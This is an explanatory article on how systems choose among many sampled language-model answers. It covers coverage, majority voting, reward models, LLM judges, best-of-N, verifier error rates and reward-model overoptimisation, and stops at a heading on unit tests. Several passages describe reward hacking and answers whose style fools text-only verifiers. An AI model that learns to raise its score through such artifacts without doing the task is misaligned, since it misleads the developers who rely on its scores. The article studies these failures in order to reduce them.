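# Choosing the correct answer among many sampled from a language model, and why verifiers that read only the text are brittle

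## Many candidate answers and one to submit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text to continue a given text, called the prompt. It often gives different answers to the same question when asked several times, and on a hard question some are right and others wrong. Developers therefore sample many answers and submit one. Each sampled answer is a candidate, and any procedure that accepts, rejects, scores or ranks candidates is a verifier. The choice is hard because the system has to make it without access to the correct answer.

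Sampling many answers can greatly increase the chance that at least one is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a coding model make 250 attempts at each of a set of real software repairs. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the problems, and at least one of the 250 attempts succeeded on 56%. Running each project's own tests showed which attempts had succeeded, but most questions people ask a language model come with no such tests.

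### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes the next probabilities from the extended text. A long answer takes thousands of draws, and one early draw can change everything after it.

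Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3, but not by both. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. The 16 multiples of 6 appear in both lists, and the question excludes them, so we subtract them twice: 50 + 33 − 32 = 51. Subtracting them only once gives 67, and not subtracting them at all gives 83. If the model has written "50 + 33" and gives a probability of 0.5 to continuing with "− 16", 0.3 to "− 32" and 0.2 to "=", sampling would lead it towards 67 half the time.

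Temperature is the setting that controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. The usual formula, as in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026), raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The three probabilities in the example become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so this model would answer 67 every time.

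In practice, outputs can vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts among 1,000 completions of one prompt sampled at temperature 0. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed over whether to give Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" or "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This can change the sums slightly, which is enough to change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

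Raising the temperature makes the sampled answers more varied. In experiments for *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), changing the temperature could make a single answer worse while making the whole set more useful. But on the programming problems in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was right peaked at 91% at a temperature of 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3.0, where the model too often samples invalid tokens.

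The strongest models still vary from run to run, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, six times each. About half of the models' shortfall on the strictest measure of consistency came from questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others.

### Coverage and selection accuracy

Coverage, also called pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each attempt independently has probability p of being right, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Ten attempts give 97% coverage when p is 0.3, and a hundred give 63% when p is 0.01. Coverage never falls as N grows, so it can overstate a model's ability. Blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question reaches 94% coverage in ten tries. As Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible text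 a non-zero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples.

Selection accuracy is the probability that the submitted candidate is correct. It cannot exceed coverage and can fall far below it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew 80 responses from an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, to each of 120 competition mathematics questions. A single response was right 75.56% of the time, and coverage at 80 responses was 91.67%. A majority vote over the 80 responses scored 78.33%, a gain of less than 3 percentage points out of a possible 16 or so.

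A made-up batch of ten candidates for the divisibility question shows how this happens. Three of the ten are correct.

| Candidate | Final answer | Correct? | Reward-model score | LLM judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | no | 0.71 | reject |
| 2 | 51 | yes | 0.64 | accept |
| 3 | 83 | no | 0.92 | accept |
| 4 | 67 | no | 0.80 | accept |
| 5 | 67 | no | 0.58 | reject |
| 6 | 51 | yes | 0.77 | accept |
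| 7 | 34 | no | 0.33 | reject |
| 8 | 67 | no | 0.74 | accept |
| 9 | 83 | no | 0.49 | reject |
| 10 | 51 | yes | 0.41 | reject |

A majority vote submits 67, the answer that four candidates share. A system that picks the highest reward-model score submits candidate 3, whose answer is 83. A system that submits the first candidate the LLM judge accepts submits candidate 2, whose answer, 51, is correct. That success is partly luck, because only two of the five candidates the judge accepts are correct. If the candidates were in random order, this system would submit a correct answer 40% of the time, compared with 30% for picking a candidate at random.

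### Kinds of verifier

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, looks only at the candidates' final answers and returns the most common one. Hariri and colleagues prefer the name plurality voting, which is more accurate because an answer can win without a majority, as 67 does above with four votes out of ten. The vote is always right when more than half of the candidates are correct, and it can still be right with fewer if the wrong answers are scattered. A program must be able to tell whether two final answers match, so the method suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but is little help with essays.

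A reward model takes the prompt and one candidate and returns a numerical score. Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and submitting the one with the highest score. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the whole answer, from process reward models, which score each step. Training a process reward model requires a label for every step. People label steps slowly, so developers often automate the labeling, counting a step as correct if a language model that continues from it reaches the right final answer within a fixed number of tries. In candidate 3, a good process reward model would give high scores to the counts of 50 and 33 and a low score to the step that adds them without a correction.

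An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to give a verdict on an answer. It reads a question and one candidate answer, or sometimes two to compare, and writes text that ends in the verdict, often after some reasoning. In one prompt template from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge is told to score a response 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The paper's pairwise template includes a warning against letting response length influence the verdict, which suggests that its designers expected this to happen.

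A reference-based judge is also given the correct answer, so it only has to compare the candidate with that answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines the verdict as a function of question, reference and candidate. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore the candidate's reasoning and any outside knowledge, and to accept only a final answer that means the same as the reference. Such a judge is no use for choosing a submission, because a system that had the correct answer would submit it, but it does show how much knowing the answer improves selection. On the 80 responses per question where the vote scored 78.33%, Hariri and colleagues got 89.17% by letting a reference-based judge choose.

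Unit tests run a program on prepared cases and return pass or fail. A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof in a formal language and returns whether every step obeys the rules. Neither estimates correctness from the wording. Tests can still be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in their software-repair benchmark had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In a set of 122 programming-contest problems, 35 came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. A proof checker is much more reliable, but it shows only that the formal statement is proved, and someone still has to make sure that this statement matches the question.

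No kind of learned verifier is best on every task. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) compares several on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, taking the first sample gave 78.0% accuracy, a majority vote 83.0%, the best LLM judge 90.2% and the best reward model 94.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge (61.1%) beat the reward model (58.4%).

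Two rates describe any verifier that accepts or rejects candidates. The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. The judge in the example accepts two of the three correct candidates, a true positive rate of 67%, and three of the seven wrong ones, a false positive rate of 43%. A reward model has the same two rates once someone sets a cut-off for its scores. At 0.6 it accepts two of the three correct candidates and four of the seven wrong ones; at 0.75 it accepts one correct and two wrong. Candidate 3 is wrong but has the highest score, so both cut-offs accept it and best-of-N submits it.

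These rates depend on both the verifier and the material it checks, so rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as verifiers of one another's answers. Verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems and missed more errors when a stronger model had written the answers.

### What the text leaves out

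Reward models, LLM judges and majority votes are all surface-text verifiers, meaning that their only evidence about a candidate is the written answer. They have no record of how the model arrived at it and no outside check on whether it is correct. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge without a reference can therefore only assess whether an answer looks correct. Candidate 3 might list the multiples under tidy headings, add 50 and 33 with no arithmetic errors, and still give the wrong answer. Candidate 10 might give the right answer in the single line "50 + 33 − 32 = 51", with no explanation.

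In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (ACL 2026), Liang, Li and colleagues consider high-branching settings, where one prompt yields many plausible candidates. They write that verifiers that work from surface text "can be influenced by stylistic artifacts", which are features of wording, length, tone or layout that change a verdict without bearing on correctness. The main alternative is to use the model's confidence, computed from its token probabilities, but they call this "often miscalibrated", meaning that answers held with 80% confidence, for example, may not turn out right 80% of the time. Their own verifier uses the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes while it writes.

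In *CLUE*, an earlier version of the work, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used stronger wording, calling text-based methods "fundamentally blind to the model's actual reasoning process". They also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a judge of the final solutions that a small model had written to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. GPT-4o accepted 57.2% of the correct solutions and 40.3% of the wrong ones. When it also received the full reasoning, its overall accuracy fell from 58.6% to 47.5%.

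A single example would establish that style can influence a verdict, but anyone building a system needs to know how often this happens and how many correct submissions are lost as a result. The claim also applies poorly to majority voting, which compares only final answers and ignores tone and layout. Voting fails when many candidates share the same wrong answer. A verifier that reads only the text can still do more than guess, because a written solution may contain everything a careful reader needs to check it. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to school mathematics problems and found valid reasoning, which a capable verifier could use, in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model seldom got right.

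### Choosing, grading and training

The evidence on verifiers comes from three different uses, and the same error does different damage in each.

When a verifier chooses an answer, only its ranking of the candidates for that question matters. A judge that accepted every answer to easy questions and rejected every answer to hard ones might be right most of the time, but it would be no help in choosing among answers to the same question. Hariri and colleagues make a related point that a confidence score can be well calibrated across questions without being useful within a single question.

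Judge errors matter less when grading a benchmark, because false acceptances and false rejections can cancel. Zhou writes the share of answers that a judge passes as accuracy times the true positive rate, plus the share of wrong answers times the false positive rate. For the ten candidates this is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.5, so the judge would report 50% accuracy when the true figure is 30%. If it had accepted one wrong candidate instead of three, it would have reported exactly 30%, even though one of its three accepted answers was wrong. Graders also usually have the reference answer. Kelly and colleagues used a reference-based judge, and when they had a second model audit the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly right. This suggests that few rejections were mistaken, but the audit did not cover the answers marked right, so it gives no estimate of false acceptances.

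In training, the verdict is used as a reward. The developer samples several candidate answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *FUSE* (2026) points out that this pipeline, like best-of-N, consists of repeated sampling followed by imperfect verification. The reward can be fairly reliable when a correct answer is available. Depending on the task, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching, a program that compares mathematical expressions, a reference-based judge, or code execution. Such rule-based checks do not extend naturally to fields such as law or medicine. According to *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (2026), the usual workaround in those fields is an LLM verifier, which is vulnerable to reward hacking, meaning that the model learns to raise its score without doing the task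 better.

Training is therefore the hardest of the three tests for a verifier. If a reward model scores candidate 3 highest, best-of-N submits one wrong answer. Training on the same score puts more answers like candidate 3 in the next batch, so the false positive rate measured at the start no longer describes the answers the verifier receives.

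## What probability theory predicts when a fallible verifier chooses

If a verifier makes mistakes at known rates, basic probability is enough to calculate selection accuracy. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy rises and then levels off if the system submits any accepted candidate, but it can rise and then fall almost to zero if the system submits the candidate with the highest score.

### Submitting any accepted candidate

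Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates and fails if the verifier accepts none. For a given question, let p be the solve rate, the probability that a single candidate is correct. Let t and f be the verifier's true and false positive rates, and N the number of candidates.

One candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). It rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so there is something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

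success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar's proof gives every candidate a random arrival time. Picking at random among the accepted candidates is then the same as taking the first accepted one to arrive. A system that samples candidates one at a time and stops at the first acceptance therefore succeeds exactly as often as one that draws all N before choosing, and it usually needs fewer samples.

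As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the probability of success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. For a question with p = 0.1 and a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.09 and s is 0.18, so the ceiling is 50%. If f is 0.01 instead, s falls to 0.099 and the ceiling rises to 91%.

| Candidates (N) | Coverage | Success, f = 0.1 | Success, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
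| 10 | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 87% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% | 91% |

With a single candidate, the verifier slightly lowers accuracy, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer when there is no other to submit. By N = 30, accuracy with the less reliable verifier has almost reached its ceiling, so further samples add little.

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Before any checking, the odds that a candidate is correct are p/(1 − p), and acceptance multiplies them by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 0.9/0.1 = 9 makes them even, a ceiling of 50%. On a harder question with p = 0.01, the same verifier turns odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 11, a ceiling of about 8%. The ceiling therefore falls as questions get harder, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

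Only the ratio t/f affects the ceiling. A stricter verifier that accepts half as many correct candidates and half as many wrong ones has the same 50% ceiling on the original question but approaches it more slowly, reaching 31% at N = 10.

### Submitting the highest score

Best-of-N uses the scores differently, and a rare error can do far more damage. Suppose that 10% of the candidates for a question are correct and score 0.9. Another 0.9% are wrong, but the reward model scores them 1.0 because of their style. The remaining 89.1% are wrong and score 0.2.

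Best-of-N submits a correct answer when the batch contains no styled candidate and at least one correct one. The first condition holds with probability 0.991^N. From this we subtract the probability that every candidate is an ordinary wrong one, 0.891^N:

success = 0.991^N − 0.891^N.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the system instead picked at random among all candidates scoring above 0.5.

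| Candidates (N) | Chance of a styled wrong answer in the batch | Best-of-N success | Random choice above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 60% | 63% |
| 30 | 24% | 73% | 89% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 92% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% | 92% |

Best-of-N accuracy peaks at about 74% with 24 candidates. Up to that point, extra samples help mainly by making the batch more likely to contain a correct answer. Beyond it, nearly every batch already has one, and extra samples mainly raise the chance of including a styled answer, one of which is enough to outrank all the correct ones. A rare stylistic artifact therefore matters more in high-branching settings. The reward model is equally accurate on individual answers at N = 10 and N = 500, but the larger batch almost always contains one of the answers it overrates most.

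Choosing at random among the answers that score above a cut-off avoids this problem, because styled answers make up only about 8% of them. Both columns use the same scores. Best-of-N fails because it prefers a score of 1.0 to one of 0.9, even though that difference doesn't indicate which answer is correct.

Iyengar's general formula for best-of-N divides the scores into bins. For each bin, it multiplies the probability that it is the highest bin containing a sample by the share of its candidates that are correct, then adds the results across bins. With enough samples, the top bin always contains at least one, so accuracy approaches the share of correct candidates in that bin, which is zero in the example.

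With an imperfect score, whether best-of-N keeps improving depends on how the scores of correct and wrong answers are distributed. If both follow bell curves of equal width, with correct answers higher on average, precision rises towards 100% at the highest scores and best-of-N keeps improving. If the wrong answers have the wider curve, they dominate the extreme scores and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The two cases can look alike in the middle of the range, where most of the data lie. For example, when Iyengar forecast best-of-16 on software repairs, replacing the measured tails of the score distribution with bell-curve tails changed the forecast from 2.4 percentage points too high to 7.4 too low.

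Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same limit from the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. If the curve starts smoothly from the corner where the verifier accepts nothing, the limit is the earlier precision ceiling with t/f replaced by the curve's slope at that corner. They also study rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one passes the cut-off. As extra computation is spent on stricter cut-offs, rejection sampling tends to the same limit as best-of-N. The 92% in the table depends on keeping the cut-off at 0.5.

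Small experiments cannot show whether accuracy will rise or fall with more samples. For rejection sampling, Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracies observed up to any given budget are compatible with one verifier whose accuracy eventually reaches 100% and another whose accuracy falls to zero. If a stricter cut-off never lowers precision, accuracy cannot fall, but it could still end up anywhere between its current level and 100%. On a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found that verifiers that performed alike with few samples diverged with many. A developer who tested the styled example at N = 10 would find 60% accuracy, against 65% for a perfect verifier, and would have little reason to expect 1% at N = 500.

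### Laws of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had measured a gentler rise and fall some years earlier. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), studied how hard one can select on a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on preference labels from the gold model, then selected answers by the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

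They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of submitted answers has moved from the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-N they calculated it as log N − (N − 1)/N, using the natural logarithm. Writing d for its square root, they found that

gain in gold score = d(α − βd),

where the constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it on an experiment that went up to N = 60,000.

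Because d grows very slowly with N, the predicted decline is gradual. If the peak came at N = 1,000, where d is about 2.43, 91% of the peak gain would remain under the law at N = 60,000, where d is about 3.16. The styled example declines much faster. One likely reason is that it describes a single question on which the top-scoring answers earn no credit, while the measured curves average over many prompts and give partial credit.

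Random noise alone would not explain even the gentle decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for higher scores keeps improving true quality, but by less than the score rises. If noise and true quality vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. The decline must therefore involve another kind of error, such as features that earn very high scores without adding quality.

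The experiment could not detect every such feature, because the gold model also reads only the text. An artifact that raised both the proxy and gold scores would have counted as a genuine improvement. The measured decline therefore includes only errors on which the two models differ.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for over-optimisation is stronger than that for any particular formula.

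More training data delays the decline. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers, with a limit K on the KL divergence. Assuming answer quality follows a normal distribution, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Raising K above roughly log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so a developer who wants to benefit from many more candidates also needs many more comparisons.

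Taken literally, the law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest proxy, their square-root curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which barely distinguishes the two. The square-root curve's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

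### Average error and a more cautious way to choose

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on how much harm a given amount of scoring error can do in the worst case, which a fitted curve cannot show. The paper describes the reward model by its mean squared error ε², the average squared gap between score and true quality over the language model's ordinary answers. It describes the language model by a coverage coefficient C, which is large when good answers are rare. For a right-or-wrong question where a sampled answer is correct with probability p, C is 1/p when the comparison is with a system that submits a random correct answer.

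With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and once N is large enough compared with C, best-of-N falls short of that standard by at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²).

The first term shrinks as sampling turns up good answers. The second grows because the average error can be small even when the error on rare answers is large. If the reward model overrates a share q of the answers by an amount e, they add qe² to the mean squared error. Best-of-N is likely to find one of them once N reaches about 1/q, and at that point a mean squared error of ε² allows e to be as large as √(Nε²). Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N loses about this much, so a sharper proof could not remove the growing term.

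Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a rate proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are 0.046 and 0.01. The gap applies mainly when answers are graded by quality rather than marked right or wrong. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N nearly matches the optimal rate if the comparison system does not raise any answer's probability too far above the language model's own. A system that submits a random correct answer meets this condition, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, 1/p. On right-or-wrong questions, the main difficulty is therefore choosing N, because the best choice depends on p and ε, and the developer seldom knows either for a particular question.

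Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can favour an answer. It works in these steps:

1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Find a baseline λ at which the candidates' weights average 1. A candidate's weight is (score − λ)/β if it scores above the baseline and zero otherwise. The developer chooses β.
3. Draw new candidates, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and submit the first one accepted. If none of N passes, submit one more draw unchecked.

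In the styled example, β = 0.05 gives a baseline of about 0.45. Ordinary wrong answers get zero weight, correct answers 9 and styled answers 11. Correct answers are eleven times as common as styled ones, so about 90% of submissions are correct, however large N becomes. But if β is below 0.0009, the baseline rises above 0.9 and every accepted answer is a styled one. The theory's recommended value, √(ε²/C), is about 0.07 here, but calculating it requires the same unknown quantities as choosing N for best-of-N. With β fixed, however, extra samples cannot push quality below a guaranteed level. In experiments on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues saw best-of-N accuracy rise and then decline as N grew, while their method kept its accuracy.

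Mean squared error is a crude guide to selection, though. In the styled example the error is 0.046, and over three quarters of that comes from scoring ordinary wrong answers 0.2 instead of 0, which does no harm because those answers still rank last. Huang and colleagues accept that their bounds may be conservative for this reason. Dorner and colleagues avoid the problem by using the ROC curve, which depends only on ranking, but their exact results apply only to right-or-wrong answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the two approaches and shows how the language model's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve together determine a sampling method's shortfall.

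### When more judges lower the ceiling

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask it several times, or to ask several judges, and follow the majority. This would work very well if the verdicts were independent and each was right more often than wrong. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) shows that if a single call is wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate, a majority of k independent calls is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/18). The majority rule is essential. If a judge wrongly accepts a certain answer a quarter of the time, a majority of three independent calls accepts it 16% of the time, but a rule that requires only one acceptance out of three accepts it 58% of the time.

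Real judges tend to make mistakes on the same answers, so Iyengar gives each candidate its own probability, q, of being accepted by a single call. As the number of calls grows, the majority vote almost always accepts candidates with q above one half and rejects those with q below it, whether or not the candidates are correct.

Let t₁ and f₁ be the true and false positive rates of a single call, and tₖ and fₖ those of a majority of k calls. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, so k calls lower it exactly when

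fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁.

In words, the ceiling falls when the majority vote multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

In Iyengar's example, the solve rate is 40%. The verifier always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, so taking a majority vote over repeated calls leaves the true positive rate at 90%. On each call, 60% of the wrong answers have a 75% chance of being accepted, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over a very large number of calls accepts 60%. The ceiling drops from 56% with one call to 54% with three, and approaches 50% as the number of calls grows.

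The ceiling can rise even when false acceptances increase. If the wrong answers stay the same but each call accepts each correct answer with probability 60%, repetition raises the true positive rate from 60% to nearly 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. Whether extra judges help therefore has to be measured, and Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for harm on one benchmark but not on another.

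### How rare false acceptances must be

Each additional candidate gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. By the union bound, the probability that it accepts at least one wrong candidate is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each candidate, Nf(1 − p). Iyengar uses this bound to compare a verifier with an ideal one that accepts correct answers at the same rate but never accepts a wrong one. The verifier's success rate is lower than the ideal one's by at most Nf(1 − p), and so by at most Nf. To keep the loss within 5 percentage points, it is enough for f to be 0.5% with 10 candidates, 0.05% with 100, and 0.0005% with 10,000.

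This is often stricter than necessary when the choice among accepted candidates is random. In the first example, with f = 0.1 and N = 10, the bound allows a loss of 90 points, but the actual loss is 18. On that question, an f of about 0.5% would keep the ceiling at 95% for any number of candidates, because sampling more also produces more correct answers.

The requirement does tighten with N for best-of-N if the wrong answers score at the top. In the styled example, the chance that 10 candidates include a styled answer is 8.6%, just under the bound of 9%. The requirement also tightens in practice for accept-or-reject selection, because developers draw thousands of candidates mainly when correct ones are rare. Reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p samples, or 3,000 if p is 0.001, and a ceiling of 91% then requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%. If the model never gets a question right,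 the best outcome is to submit nothing, but a verifier with f = 1% will accept at least one of 100 wrong candidates 63% of the time.

Lu calculates how many judge calls would be enough to reach such low rates. Suppose a judge accepts any given wrong candidate at most a third of the time on each independent call. A majority vote over at least 18 log(M/δ) calls per candidate is then enough to keep the total chance of a false acceptance over M candidates below δ. For δ = 5%, that is 179 calls per candidate with 1,000 candidates and 303 with a million. The number grows slowly, but the assumption is demanding. It fails if the batch contains even one wrong answer that most calls accept, and a larger batch is more likely to contain one.

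### How far the assumptions hold

All the exact formulas assume that the candidates are independent once the question is fixed. Separate samples from one model meet this condition if the verifier checks each one alone. Duplicate answers don't break this independence, but they can make the error rate on a particular question very high. If half of the wrong answers to the divisibility question are 67, and the judge accepts all of those, then f is at least 50% on that question, even if it averages 5% across a benchmark. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.9, the ceiling on that question would be at most 44%, compared with 89% if f were 5%.

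Independence fails when a system writes new candidates after seeing what happened to earlier ones, or when a judge compares candidates side by side. Iyengar warns that dependence between candidates could bias the formula, especially at large N. In an extreme case from Lu, a system tries 100 candidate programs in turn against the same hidden test, and each program passes only one of 100 possible tests, a different one for each program. The first program has a 1% chance of passing. If the first 99 fail, the last is certain to pass, although it is no better than the others.

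Error rates and solve rates also vary between questions, so putting benchmark averages into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose the model has a solve rate of 20% on half the questions and never solves the rest. The average solve rate is still 10%, but with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 the average ceiling is 35% instead of 50%. Variation in f raises the average ceiling instead. If every question has p = 0.1, and f is zero on half of them and 0.2 on the others, the average ceiling is 67%. Using averages can therefore overestimate or underestimate the ceiling, and the error is harder to predict when judges are more lenient on some kinds of question than others. Variation in solve rates can also have a large effect on coverage alone. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average solve rate of 27% on problems from a mathematics benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage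 in ten attempts would be 96%. The figure based on each problem's own solve rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The success formula and the ROC results also assume that every answer is either right or wrong. This assumption suits a numerical answer better than an essay or a piece of advice, where p, t and f all depend on what someone counts as acceptable. Huang and colleagues' bounds allow for degrees of quality, but they contain unspecified constants and rely on worst-case reasoning. Even in mathematics, a solution may reach the correct number through invalid reasoning. If such solutions count as correct, the formula predicts how often the system submits the right number rather than how often it submits a sound solution.

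## How often verifiers pick the right answer from stored samples

The formulas calculate selection accuracy from a verifier's error rates, which researchers must first measure. They usually do this with stored samples. They draw many candidates for each question once, label each candidate with a trusted checker, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests, and then try different selectors on the same pool.

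### Replaying selectors on one pool

We can treat the ten candidates for the divisibility question as a small pool, from which there are 120 ways to take three. All three candidates are wrong in 35 of these groups, so coverage at N = 3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. To replay best-of-3, we pick the candidate with the highest reward-model score in each group. That candidate is correct in 27 of the 120 groups, a selection accuracy of 22.5%. Picking at random would be right 30% of the time, so the reward model does worse than chance on this question.

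Real studies do the same with larger pools of samples. Brown and colleagues counted groups this way to calculate coverage from 10,000 samples per problem, and they averaged each selector's results over 100 random subsets of each size. Because every selector chooses from the same answers, none benefits from a lucky draw. Replays also need little computing power. Iyengar used one laptop to run experiments on seven benchmarks, with samples and verdicts that other groups had published.

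A replay can show that a judge accepted a wrong answer, but not why. If a judge accepts candidate 3, it may have done so because of the tidy headings, or it may have made the same counting mistake. To find out which, an experimenter would have to change the headings and leave the mathematics alone. The design also depends on a trusted checker, so nearly all results come from mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. A judge's error rates on legal advice or essays could be quite different.

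Even trusted answer labels can contain mistakes. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems. The model produced the listed answer at least once for every problem but one, and the listed answer to that problem was wrong.

### Selection stalls while coverage rises

The basic method goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, whose 2021 OpenAI paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* introduced GSM8K. They fine-tuned a language model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On each test problem, they drew 100 new solutions and submitted the one the verifier scored highest. With two 6-billion-parameter models, this did slightly better than a single answer from a fine-tuned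 175-billion-parameter model.

Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" then outweighed the benefits of searching further. Theory predicts this pattern for best-of-N when some wrong answers get the highest scores. To keep one overrated solution from deciding the final answer alone, they took a vote among several top-scoring solutions. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates and about the top 30 of 3,200.

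Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Since even small verifiers worked well, the researchers suspected that verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. They did not test which features of the text the verifiers used.

Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison on a far larger scale in 2024. They tried a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

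Voting levels off because a moderate sample is enough to identify the most common final answer, and a rare correct answer will not overtake it. A reward model could in principle pick the rare answer. The one in this experiment ranked highly on the reasoning section of a public reward-model leaderboard, but its selections barely improved with 9,900 more candidates.

A better verifier might not close the whole gap, because some of the coverage may be luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, reaches 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts. Many of those successes are probably guesses at a short numerical answer. Brown and colleagues found mostly valid reasoning in the solutions they checked, but those came from GSM8K, which is easier, so they don't show how many of the rare correct answers on MATH contain reasoning that a verifier could recognise.

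### Unit tests that let errors through

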